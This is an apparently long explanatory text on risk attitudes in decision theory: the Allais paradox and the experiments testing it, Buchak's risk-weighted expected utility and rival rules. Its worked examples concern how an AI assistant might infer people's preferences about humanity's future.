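Grace's caution comes from how she weights probabilities. She gives the chance of extinction a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.3, which violates expected utility theory.

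### Questions that separate them

Emil would make the same choice between any two lotteries over these futures as a person who puts M at about 77.5 out of 100 and, like Dora, averages values, because the two have the same utilities. To tell them apart, an assistant would have to ask how the gaps in value between the futures compare. Emil would say the step from X to M is one and a half times as big as the step from M to F, while the other person would say it is more than three times as big. If Greaves is right, they may partly be using the word "big" differently.

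Gambles can distinguish Emil from Grace, but the obvious ones don't. The standard gamble gives both of them the same turning point for M, about 77.5%. For any lottery that offers a future of value v with probability p and X otherwise, Emil's score is p√v and Grace's is p²v, the square of his, so they rank all such lotteries in the same order. An assistant could put eight standard gambles to each of them, enough to fix the utilities of ten futures, and get identical answers. The asteroid that wipes out humanity half the time doesn't distinguish them either, because both still refuse the bold plan.

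A shared chance of good luck does separate them. Suppose humanity has an even chance of reaching F whatever the assistant does, and the assistant's plan matters only if that doesn't happen. The cautious plan now leads to F or M with equal probability. The bold plan leads to F with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and to X with probability 0.15.

Emil still refuses the bold plan, which scores 8.5 against about 8.87. Grace switches to it. The cautious plan guarantees her at least 60 and gives her an even chance of another 40, which she weights at 0.5² = 0.25, so it scores 70. The bold plan scores 0.85² × 100 = 72.25. The good luck is the same under both plans, so her switch violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to F, M and X can fit both of her answers. Her gambles therefore don't yield a scale of value, so Greaves's suggestion that we let gambles define that scale doesn't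 work for her. People make mistakes, so an assistant should try several versions of the question before concluding that someone is like Grace.

### How an assistant goes wrong

Suppose an assistant has asked Grace only about standard gambles and has concluded that she is like Emil. In the case just described, it would turn down the bold plan, which she wants. It could also accept a plan she doesn't want. Take a future, N, which Emil and Grace both put at 80, and a plan that leads to F with probability 0.6 and to M otherwise. Emil prefers the plan to N, by about 9.10 to 8.94. Grace scores the plan at 60 + 0.6² × 40 = 74.4 and prefers N, but the assistant would accept the plan. Emil's square-root curve is steep near extinction and nearly straight higher up, so he is much less cautious when extinction isn't a possible result. Grace weights probabilities in the same way wherever the outcomes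 lie.

Mistaking Emil for someone who averages values can cause harm only when the assistant has to work out a utility it doesn't already have. Suppose Emil says that R, in which civilisation collapses and slowly recovers, is halfway between X and M. An assistant that treated his utilities as values would give R half of M's 0.775, or about 0.39. It would then trade R for a 45% chance of F and a 55% chance of extinction. Emil would refuse that trade, because his value for R is 30, which makes its utility the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55.

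An assistant might also notice that Dora is cautious about resources and decide that she dislikes risk in general. Suppose she thinks that every life saved matters equally. Given a choice between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or nobody, she would want the gamble, but the assistant might well choose the certain 100 for her.

Dyer and Sarin hoped that separating the two curves would help with unfamiliar choices. A car buyer may find it easy to answer questions about gambles on the car's price but hard to answer questions about gambles on its appearance. An analyst could work out the buyer's relative risk attitude from the price questions, then combine it with how strongly the buyer prefers one look to another. This assumes that a person's relative risk attitude is the same whatever the subject, which Dyer and Sarin offered as a conjecture to test.

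Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, describe a traveller whose choices between gambles on holidays can't be predicted from how much money he thinks each holiday is worth. He finds a holiday in Rome exactly as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. He is risk-neutral about money, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900 to him. Yet he prefers an even chance of Rome or Barcelona to a certain trip to New York, because he minds risk less when it concerns which city he will visit than when it concerns money.

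In their model, people sort outcomes into domains and may have a different attitude to risk in each. An analyst can discover the domains by checking whether certain indifferences between gambles still hold when a third outcome is mixed in. If outcomes belong to the same domain, the analyst can apply an estimate of risk aversion from one choice to another, for example from health insurance to investments. Otherwise the analyst needs a new estimate. An assistant that knew Emil only from his insurance policies would need to run this check before assuming he was equally cautious about extinction.

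## The Allais pattern and what experiments show about it

Grace gave up the cautious plan once both plans came with the same even chance of F, and no utilities could fit both her answers. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices about money in which many people make a similar switch. Economists still disagree about how common the switch is and whether it is a mistake.

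### The four gambles

Allais used francs, but most later versions use dollars. Someone chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D.

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.
- C: $1 million with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing.
- D: $5 million with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

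People who show the Allais pattern choose A over B and D over C. They choose A because it makes them rich for certain, while B carries a small chance of winning nothing. With C and D they will probably win nothing anyway, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so they choose D for its bigger prize.

No utilities fit both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires

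u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so supposing that the person gets very little out of the extra $4 million doesn't remove the contradiction.

The conflict with independence is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

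| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. On the other 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. The two questions differ only in whether those 89 tickets pay $1 million or nothing, and independence implies that this shouldn't affect the choice. Economists call this the *common-consequence* form of the pattern.

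### Scaling down the chances

Allais also described a *common-ratio* form. In the best-known version, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and also between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice has the same prizes as the first, with both probabilities divided by four. If winning nothing has utility 0, someone who takes the certain 3,000 has u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000), so that person should also take the 25% chance of 3,000.

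Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) report in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose the certain 3,000, but 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000, so at least 45% must have made both choices.

A person can show one form without the other. Grace never shows the common-ratio form, because she squares probabilities. Dividing both probabilities by four, for example, divides both of her scores by sixteen, so their ranking stays the same.

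### The same gambles with futures as prizes

The same choices can be posed about humanity's future, with X in place of nothing, M in place of $1 million and F in place of $5 million. A guarantees that humanity is safe. B gives a 10% chance of flourishing and a 1% chance of extinction, and otherwise keeps humanity safe. In C and D, humanity will probably go extinct whichever is chosen, perhaps because an asteroid has an 89% chance of hitting. C leads to M if the asteroid misses. D raises the total chance of extinction to 90% but leads to F in the remaining 10%.

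If X has utility 0 and F has utility 1, a person who maximises expected utility chooses A and C when u(M) is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and B and D when it is below. Ada's u(M) is 0.9, just below the threshold, so she would choose B and D, accepting B's 1% risk of extinction despite her caution. Grace chooses A and D because her rule weights the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. It gives A a score of 60 and B about 59.2, while C scores 0.73 and D scores 1.

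Many people might agree with Grace that a safe world isn't worth risking, but that people in a nearly doomed one might as well try for a very good outcome. This is a guess, because none of the experiments described below used whole futures as prizes. Nearly all used money, which was usually hypothetical when the sums were large.

### How much depends on the design

Experiments do not reliably reproduce the Allais pattern. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments on the common-consequence form and called the pattern fragile. It appeared in 38 experiments, 27 showed no systematic effect, and in the other 16 the reverse pattern, B with C, was the more common violation. The common-ratio form of the pattern appeared somewhat more often. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio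 effect?*, found it in 85 of 143 designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

A few experiments in the common-consequence collection show what affects how often people display the Allais pattern. John Conlisk gave people Allais's gambles either as plain probabilities or in stages, as lotteries whose prizes were further lotteries. Colin Camerer varied the size of imaginary prizes. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller compared a representative sample of the Dutch public with students. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues paid small real prizes and changed the probabilities.

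| Experimenters | Design | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk | imaginary millions, plain probabilities | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk | imaginary millions, in stages | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Camerer | large imaginary prizes | 30 | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| Camerer | small imaginary prizes | 20 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Huck and Müller | Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
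| Huck and Müller | Dutch public, small real prizes | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller | students, small real prizes | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues | small real prizes, nearly even split of probabilities | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Conlisk's result counts against the view that the pattern expresses a settled attitude to risk, because the prizes and their final chances were the same in both versions. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that stages make the problem easier to think through. Stages might also change the question slightly by leading people to imagine that the early part is already over. But describing the chances as frequencies can have a similar effect. In one common-ratio experiment from Blavatskyy and colleagues' other collection, 54 of 137 people showed the pattern when they read plain probabilities, and 11 of 137 did when they read frequencies.

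The size of the prizes matters more for futures. In Camerer's small samples, people showed the pattern far more often when the top prize was worth about $44,000 in 2010 dollars than when it was worth about $18, although both prizes were imaginary. Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to show it in the rare real decisions where a great deal is at stake. Decisions about the future of humanity would surely qualify, but imaginary extinction is very different from imaginary millions, and nobody has tested whether the finding carries over.

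Across all the experiments with imaginary money, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse, but with real money the reverse was slightly more common. The experiments with real money also used small prizes and often different probabilities, so the real money itself may not be what caused the difference.

The Allais pattern depends on those probabilities. Moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points away from $1 million, and Allais gave ten of them to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters split the points about evenly, as Baillon and colleagues did, many people choose B and C instead. Extra caution about the worst outcome can't explain this reverse pattern. Neither Grace's rule nor expected utility produces it, whatever the prizes and probabilities.

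On the other hand, a design in which the pattern doesn't appear is weak evidence that people follow expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who distorts probabilities and so violates independence. They tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities in common-ratio questions, and this person's choices revealed the violation in only 383. In most of the others, one option was so much better that the distortion didn't change the choice, so experimenters need to offer options of similar value to detect a violation.

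### Careless answers and real preferences

People often answer the same question differently when they see it twice, and this alone can produce what looks like a common-ratio pattern. Suppose everyone in a group follows expected utility and prefers the certain 3,000. Cutting both probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so random errors affect more choices. For example, 80% might choose the safer option at first and only 55% after the change. A quarter of the group would seem to have switched, although nobody's preferences violate independence.

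McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people for valuations. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, a participant would first state the certain amount they consider as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. They would then state the amount for which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility implies that the two amounts are equal, and the researchers found no systematic difference between them. The same people also made ordinary choices, and those results showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect without any underlying preference for that pattern.

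Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise distorts valuations too. If each further dollar adds less utility than the last, a slip upwards in utility corresponds to more dollars than an equal slip downwards. Noise therefore raises the average valuation, and it can do so by different amounts in the two questions. They favour a stricter test of choices, which counts the common-ratio pattern only when most people take the safer option before the scaling and most take the riskier one afterwards. In the group just described, slips could push the second choice towards an even split but not past it.

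By that standard, 41% of the 143 common-ratio designs show the pattern and 7% show the reverse. Kahneman and Tversky's result easily meets it. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the pattern and its reverse each appear in 10% of the designs, so the disagreement is partly over which prizes and probabilities to test.

Even the stricter test can find a violation where there is none if people differ in both their preferences and their error rates. Suppose 70% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects preferred the safer option in both questions, and always chose it at first but chose at random after the scaling. The other 30% preferred the riskier option both times, but a third of them chose the safer one by mistake at first and none did later. That would give exactly the published 80% and 65" without any preference that violates independence, but it requires one group to start choosing at random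 just as the other stops making mistakes. A test that allows for every such arrangement will rarely detect a violation. In Echenique and Tserenjigmid's simulations of a person who violated expected utility, it detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 runs, while their majority test detected it in 9,727.

The latest large experiment suggests that people's preferences do violate independence, but not always in the way Allais described. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of probabilities. Both forms of the pattern appeared near the classic numbers. Over much of the remaining range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect was strongly reversed.

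Participants also tended to value a mixture of two options above both of them, whereas independence implies that the mixture's value lies between theirs. One of the paper's examples starts from $27 for certain and a 90% chance of $35. A mixture of the two might pay $27 with probability 0.90, $35 with probability 0.09, and otherwise nothing.

Neither expected utility nor the leading alternatives can produce that combination. It was also far from universal. The most common set of preferences accounted for only 15% of observations, and the researchers estimate that about half of the variation in valuations came from real differences between people and the rest from noise. An assistant that knew only how Ada answered Allais's original questions would therefore have little idea how she would answer questions with different probabilities.

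### What people think of their own choices

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon made an early attempt to find out whether people would stand by their choices, which counting the choices can't show. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) describes his study. After making their choices, subjects read two prepared arguments and said which was more logical. One supported A and C on the grounds that the shared tickets are irrelevant. The other supported A and D, because A is safe while C and D are both likely to pay nothing. In one experiment, 40% of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80% preferred the argument for them.

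So at least four in ten found the Allais reasoning better although they hadn't chosen that way. This counts against the idea that the pattern is only a mistake that anyone would reject on reflection. But in another experiment, which presented the problem less numerically, only 50% preferred the Allais argument. People's approval of an argument, like their choices, evidently depends on how the problem is presented.

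Adam Oliver's 2003 study used health outcomes, which are closer to whole futures than money is, since people want health largely for its own sake. Buchak reports that 14 of Oliver's 38 subjects showed the pattern, and that seven of those 14 gave reasons for both choices. Two seemed to give extra weight to the worse outcomes, which Buchak thinks a rational person may do. Two others seemed to treat the outcome they could have for certain as already theirs, so that ending up with less felt like a loss. The other three gave a mix of these reasons.

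The philosopher James Joyce thinks this sense of loss can explain the Allais pattern, and both he and Buchak regard it as irrational when it depends on how someone describes the options. Seven people are far too few to show which motive is more common, but their answers suggest that two people can choose the same way when only one has an attitude an assistant ought to respect.

The best-known convert was Savage, whose sure-thing principle rules the pattern out. He had chosen A and D, then changed D to C after laying the gambles out as tickets, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would do the same. They showed 110 subjects, mostly students, rules in pictures, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. Subjects decided whether each rule should determine a choice for them, knowing that their payment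 might depend on it. Independence was one of six axioms among the rules, and 83% wanted to follow it. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, they also offered the opposite of each axiom, and only 14% chose the opposite of independence.

The subjects then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Of those who had picked independence, 75% broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects each broken rule next to the choices that broke it, and let them change either, both or neither. Across all six axioms, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

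The figures for revision pool some very different axioms, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that most violations are mistakes. One axiom, for instance, requires only that a person who picks one lottery over another keeps doing so. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data axiom by axiom. People did seem to regard it as a mistake to break transitivity, or to change their choice between two lotteries because a third was available. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people regarded violating independence as a mistake. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a harder axiom even when someone points it out. If so, leaving the choices unchanged isn't a considered defence of them either.

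Critics have also questioned the design. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports their worry that independence looks more attractive next to deliberately silly rules, especially when nobody mentions reasons for rejecting it, such as the prospect of regret. Only people who had endorsed a rule could reconsider breaking it, so the design provides little evidence about those who rejected independence from the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck themselves say they haven't shown that violations are mistakes in general.

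Another suspicion is that people find gambles hard to evaluate. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea had people value both gambles and riskless payments, whose certain amount they had to work out from the same kind of description. They misjudged the riskless payments in much the same way as the gambles, which suggests that complexity rather than risk caused the errors. Critics who reanalyzed his data argued that many participants had misunderstood the instructions, and that the resemblance was largely due to those participants. Oprea's experiment measured how people value single gambles, so it bears only indirectly on Allais's pairs.

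Suppose Ada tells an assistant she would choose A and D with futures as the prizes. Even if that is a mistake, the axiom doesn't determine which answer she should change. Savage's correction would change D to C, so that she always protects M. Changing A to B instead would have her accept a 1% risk of extinction in a world that was safe. An assistant that fitted the nearest utilities to her answers would be making this decision for her. It would do better to show her the tickets, put the choices to her in several formats, and give her the best arguments on both sides. She can then decide which answer to change, if any, and if she keeps both, nothing in these experiments justifies overruling her.

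## Risk-weighted expected utility and related rules

If Ada keeps both of her answers, an assistant can't work out which plans she wants by averaging utilities, so it needs a different rule. The best-known rule among philosophers is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, which Grace has been using all along. It changes expected utility in only one place, which is easiest to see after rewriting the average.

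### Building the formula

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) describes a man choosing between a stable but dull job, with utility 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of doing very well (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's 4.

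We can get the same total by working up from the worst outcome to the best. The man is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of the last 1. The sum is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

REU applies a risk function, r, to each of these chances. Order the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and write Pᵢ for the chance of doing at least as well as outcome i. Then

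REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r is 0 when the probability p is 0, is 1 when p is 1, and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, and the man should take the stable job. If r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth about 4.88, and he should join it.

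Rearranging the terms gives each outcome a weight of r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁) instead of its own probability. With r(p) = p², failure has a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, although its probability is 0.2. Any r that gets steeper as p rises shifts weight towards the worse outcomes, and Buchak calls people with such functions *risk-avoidant*.

### The Allais gambles again

Suppose Hugo puts M halfway between extinction (X) and flourishing (F), so that X, M and F have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and his risk function is r(p) = p². The four Allais gambles with futures as prizes then have the following values.

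| | Chance of at least M | Chance of F | Expected utility | Hugo's REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |

Hugo chooses A and D. Someone with the same utilities who averaged them would choose B and D.

In both pairs, the bolder option lowers the chance of avoiding extinction by one percentage point and adds a 10% chance of F. Hugo values that 10% chance of going from M to F at 0.01 each time. In the first pair, the chance of avoiding extinction falls from 100% to 99%, which he counts as a loss of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, so the gain is too small to make up for it. In the second, it falls from 11% to 10%, a loss of only 0.0021, which the gain more than makes up for.

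With this risk function, anyone whose utility for M is between about 33% and 83% of the way from X to F shows the pattern. Ada does too, if she squares probabilities. She finds M as good as a 90% chance of F, so her utility for M is 0.9² = 0.81, and she narrowly prefers D to C. The same utility and risk function now fit all three of her answers. However, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that REU cannot easily produce the pattern once the outcomes are described in full.

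### What is left of independence

Hugo violates independence because r applies to the chance of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome, and that chance includes whatever the two options share. Adding a shared chance of M moves both options to a steeper part of r. If r were a straight line, adding this chance would not change his preference between them.

Hugo still satisfies a weaker version of the axiom, which requires independence only when all the options put the tickets in the same order from worst to best. Buchak calls such options *comonotonic*. The four options in the 100-ticket example don't share an order. Tickets 12 to 100 give M under both A and B, and X under both C and D. Ticket 1 is worse than these shared tickets under B but better under C. If the shared tickets under C and D instead led to something even worse than extinction, they would still be the worst tickets under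 both, and Hugo would still prefer D by exactly 0.0079.

Buchak illustrates the restriction in *Risk and Tradeoffs* with a fair coin. Someone is indifferent between these two gambles:

- $10 on heads and $150 on tails
- nothing on heads and $170 on tails

So an extra $10 on heads makes up for $20 less on tails. The person would make the same trade if heads paid $100 to begin with, and also if heads paid nothing and tails paid $70. If they evaluated each outcome separately, they should also be willing to make the trade when heads pays $100 and tails pays $70. But they refuse, because the $20 would now come from the worse side of the coin. Someone who values every dollar equally and has r(½) = ⅓ would give these answers. Buchak compares this to thinking it fair to take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the other way round.

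Such trades can also reveal utilities. Suppose that tails always leads to something better than heads. If moving from X to M on heads makes up for some sacrifice on tails, and moving from M to F on heads makes up for the same sacrifice, then M is halfway between X and F in utility. An assistant that learned this about Hugo could find his risk function from standard gambles. He finds M as good as a 71% chance of F, so r(0.71) must be about a half. Buchak proved that if someone's preferences satisfy her axioms, they determine a single risk function, a single set of probabilities, and utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. With REU, we can derive a scale of value from Grace's gambles, which we could not do with expected utility.

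Another of Buchak's axioms rules out the possibility that Hugo is just a pessimist who overestimates the chance of extinction. It requires that someone who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another would do so whatever the prizes are. Hugo's beliefs therefore don't depend on which outcome would be good for him. Like Grace, he accepts the stated chance of extinction and gives it more weight.

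He also never turns down a higher chance of a better outcome, since it can't lower his score. But Ahmed argues in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's 2013 book of the same name, that this isn't enough. Suppose you prefer one lottery ticket to another and are offered a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives you your preferred ticket on heads, the second gives you the other ticket on heads, and both give you the same fixed prize on tails. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that you should want the first toss. REU allows you to want the second, and Grace made the equivalent choice when she switched to the bold plan.

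Buchak replies that a ticket isn't a final outcome. If one toss gave a better outcome than the other in every state of the world, a follower of REU would never want the worse toss. But each ticket wins in some states where the other loses, and tossing the coin first changes where those wins and losses rank among all the results. So part of a gamble has no fixed value of its own, as Briggs (2015) also notes in *Risk and Rationality*, another review of the book. This makes an assistant's work harder, because it has to evaluate each of Hugo's plans as a whole. When Ada followed expected utility, it could value a branch once and reuse that value in every plan containing the branch. Critics also object to what happens when people like Hugo make several choices in a row or turn down free information.

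### A third ingredient

Buchak thinks the formula describes both what people do and how they may rationally pursue what they want, though it could be just a convenient description of their behavior.

Buchak argues, against the usual view, that knowing how much you want each possible result and how likely each action is to bring it about isn't enough to settle what to do. One action might guarantee a fairly good result, while another might lead to an excellent one or to nothing. Two people could agree about how good and how likely each result is and still disagree about which action to take. They also have to decide how much a better worst case is worth compared with a better best case. Expected utility theory requires everyone to give the same answer to this question, r(p) = p.

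The risk function represents how a person weighs the chance of better outcomes against the risk of worse ones. Hugo wants the same things as an expected utility maximiser with his utilities, but he has a different strategy for getting them. Buchak says the risk function isn't a belief, since it doesn't describe how the world is. It isn't a desire for safety either. If Hugo disliked having taken a risk, that would make some futures worse for him, so it would belong in their utilities.

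A result by the economist Matthew Rabin helps Buchak's case for keeping caution separate from utility. Suppose someone always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are. Expected utility can explain this only if each extra dollar is worth noticeably less to them than the last. Rabin proved that someone who does this and maximizes expected utility must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money, which hardly anyone would do. Someone who values every dollar equally and squares the probability of winning would also turn down the small bet, but would accept the large one if the possible gain were above $3,000. This doesn't show that it is rational to turn down the small bet. But an assistant that used expected utility to interpret people's caution about small bets could badly overestimate their caution about large ones.

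### Is averaging the only neutral strategy?

Buchak calls people with r(p) = p *globally neutral*. A critic may say that a rational person should be globally neutral, because a percentage point of probability is the same size wherever it falls. When Hugo gives more weight to the last percentage point before certainty than to the eleventh, he seems biased towards some possibilities over others that are just as likely.

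One traditional argument for neutrality is that the option with the higher average does better in the long run. This is a good reason to follow the average over thousands of small independent bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such arguments have fallen somewhat out of favour. They also don't apply well to whole futures, because humanity gets only one.

Richard Pettigrew argues for expected utility by treating the value someone gives to an option as an estimate of how good its result will be. Buchak discusses his argument in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, another pays 100 if the same coin lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50. A person who squares probabilities, whom Buchak calls Rhoda, values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and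 the other 0. If we measure errors by squaring them, the expected utility maximiser's errors add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, while Rhoda's add up to 5,625 + 625 = 6,250. Rhoda's total error is therefore certain to be larger, and Pettigrew proved that something similar happens to anyone who departs from expected utility.

Buchak replies that the value of an option is meant to rank it against others by how well it serves a person's ends, and isn't an estimate. Rhoda also cares more about being right when things go badly, so she has no reason to accept a measure that counts every error alike. The result also depends on squaring the errors. If we add up the absolute errors instead, both people are off by 100 whichever way the coin lands.

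Buchak concedes that her theory has a drawback, since we can no longer think of Rhoda as trying to estimate each option's value as accurately as possible in the ordinary sense. But the reply succeeds against Pettigrew's argument, because an average's accuracy as an estimate can be a reason to follow it only for someone who already wants an average. The reply gives nobody a reason to square probabilities, and Buchak doesn't seek one. In her view, people who average are also rational, and their opponents need only show that averaging isn't required.

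### Earlier rules of the same kind

The formula is older than Buchak's theory. The economist John Quiggin published it in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility", and economists now call the whole family of such rules *rank-dependent* because an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Quiggin took the probabilities as given and meant to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak lets the probabilities be the person's own beliefs and argues that the choices are rational.

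In the same decade David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed a version that attaches weights directly to events, without probabilities. This looks useful when nobody knows the chance of extinction. But it uses a single number for both what someone believes and how cautious they are, and an assistant has to keep these separate.

Prospect theory, by Kahneman and Tversky, is the most influential account of how people actually choose. Its 1979 version weighted each outcome's probability separately, so dividing an outcome into equally good versions could change its total weight. If Hugo squared each probability, a 10% chance of F would have a weight of 0.01, but two equally good versions of F with a 5% chance each would have a total weight of only 0.005. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this problem in 1992 by adopting rank-dependent weights.

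Their theory also treats outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. A person who regards M as normal sees extinction as a loss. If they had come to expect extinction instead, they would see M as a gain and might choose differently between the same plans. People may well behave this way, but an assistant that honoured such preferences could change what someone wanted by describing the same outcomes differently.

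Allais proposed adding to a gamble's expected utility a term for how spread out its outcomes are. Simple versions of this idea go badly wrong. Suppose Hugo subtracted the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. M for certain would score 1. A 99% chance of M and a 1% chance of F would have a higher average, 1.01, but subtracting the standard deviation of about 0.10 would lower the score to 0.91. Hugo would turn down a chance of something better, with no risk of anything worse, because it was uncertain. REU can't lead to this, because the chance of F only adds to the score.

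### Weights attached to outcomes

Hugo finds M for certain exactly as good as a 70.7% chance of F, since both score 1. If a coin toss decided between them, he would have an 85.4% chance of at least M, including a 35.4% chance of F. That scores only 0.854² + 0.354², or about 0.85, so he would give up a good deal to avoid tossing a coin between two options he likes equally.

In *Rational risk-aversion* (2024), Bottomley and Williamson argue that no rational person should be like this. They defend an axiom called *betweenness*, which requires anyone who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent to randomising between them as well. It is weaker than independence. Their alternative to REU is *weighted-linear utility*, a rule that goes back to work by the economist Soo Hong Chew around 1980. It gives each outcome a weight, w, that depends on what the outcome is and not on its rank:

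WLU = (p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ)

If all the weights are equal, this rule is the same as expected utility. A cautious person gives worse outcomes larger weights. Suppose Iris has Hugo's utilities and gives X, M and F weights of 10, 1 and 0.8. Her scores for the Allais gambles are 1 for A, 0.981 for B, 0.0122 for C and 0.0176 for D, so she chooses A and D as well. But she doesn't mind tossing a coin between options she likes equally.

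Bottomley and Williamson also object that REU doesn't let people be more cautious when more is at stake. In any toss between two futures, Hugo gives the worse one a weight of 0.75. Iris gives extinction a share of 0.91 in a toss between X and M, but she gives M only 0.56 in a toss between M and F, so she is nearly neutral once humanity is safe. Many people who worry about extinction are probably more like Iris than Hugo.

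Betweenness is open to question, though. Machina's mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child, and if her reason is good, the axiom is too strong. Subjects in the latest experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues often valued a mixture above both of its parts. Betweenness rules this out for Iris, and Hugo can't do it either, because his risk function only makes mixing worse.

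Economists have also developed more permissive rules. Grant, Roorda and Yang, in *Expected balanced uncertain utility*, require only betweenness for choices with known probabilities, and they also allow Allais-type choices. Honda and Sun (2024) let a person use different utility functions for different lotteries, which permits violations of independence that the leading alternatives can't produce. But an assistant has to learn everything such a rule leaves open, so under a more permissive rule it can infer less about Ada's other choices from a few of her answers.

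### Geometric averages

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematics of rational agents, proposed a different kind of change in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts from 2022. He recommends often replacing the ordinary average with the geometric one, which multiplies utilities together instead of adding them:

G = u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂ × … × uₙ^pₙ

This makes very bad outcomes matter more. If extinction has utility 0, any chance of it brings the whole product down to 0. The rule's rankings therefore depend on where the zero is set, unlike those of expected utility or REU.

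The geometric average G doesn't violate independence when it is used alone on lotteries. The logarithm of G is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the utilities, so when all the utilities are above zero, a person who maximises G is like Emil with a different curve and doesn't show the Allais pattern.

Independence fails when someone uses both kinds of average. Garrabrant suggests, for example, taking the ordinary average over chances for each person and then the geometric average across people. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to whichever child gets it and the other child gets 0. Giving it to the son outright scores √(1 × 0) = 0. A coin toss gives each child an average of 0.5 and scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. This rule reproduces the mother's preference for the toss, but it does so through fairness between people, so it doesn't account for Hugo, who violates independence when only his own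 view of the future is involved.

### Infinite weight on the worst case

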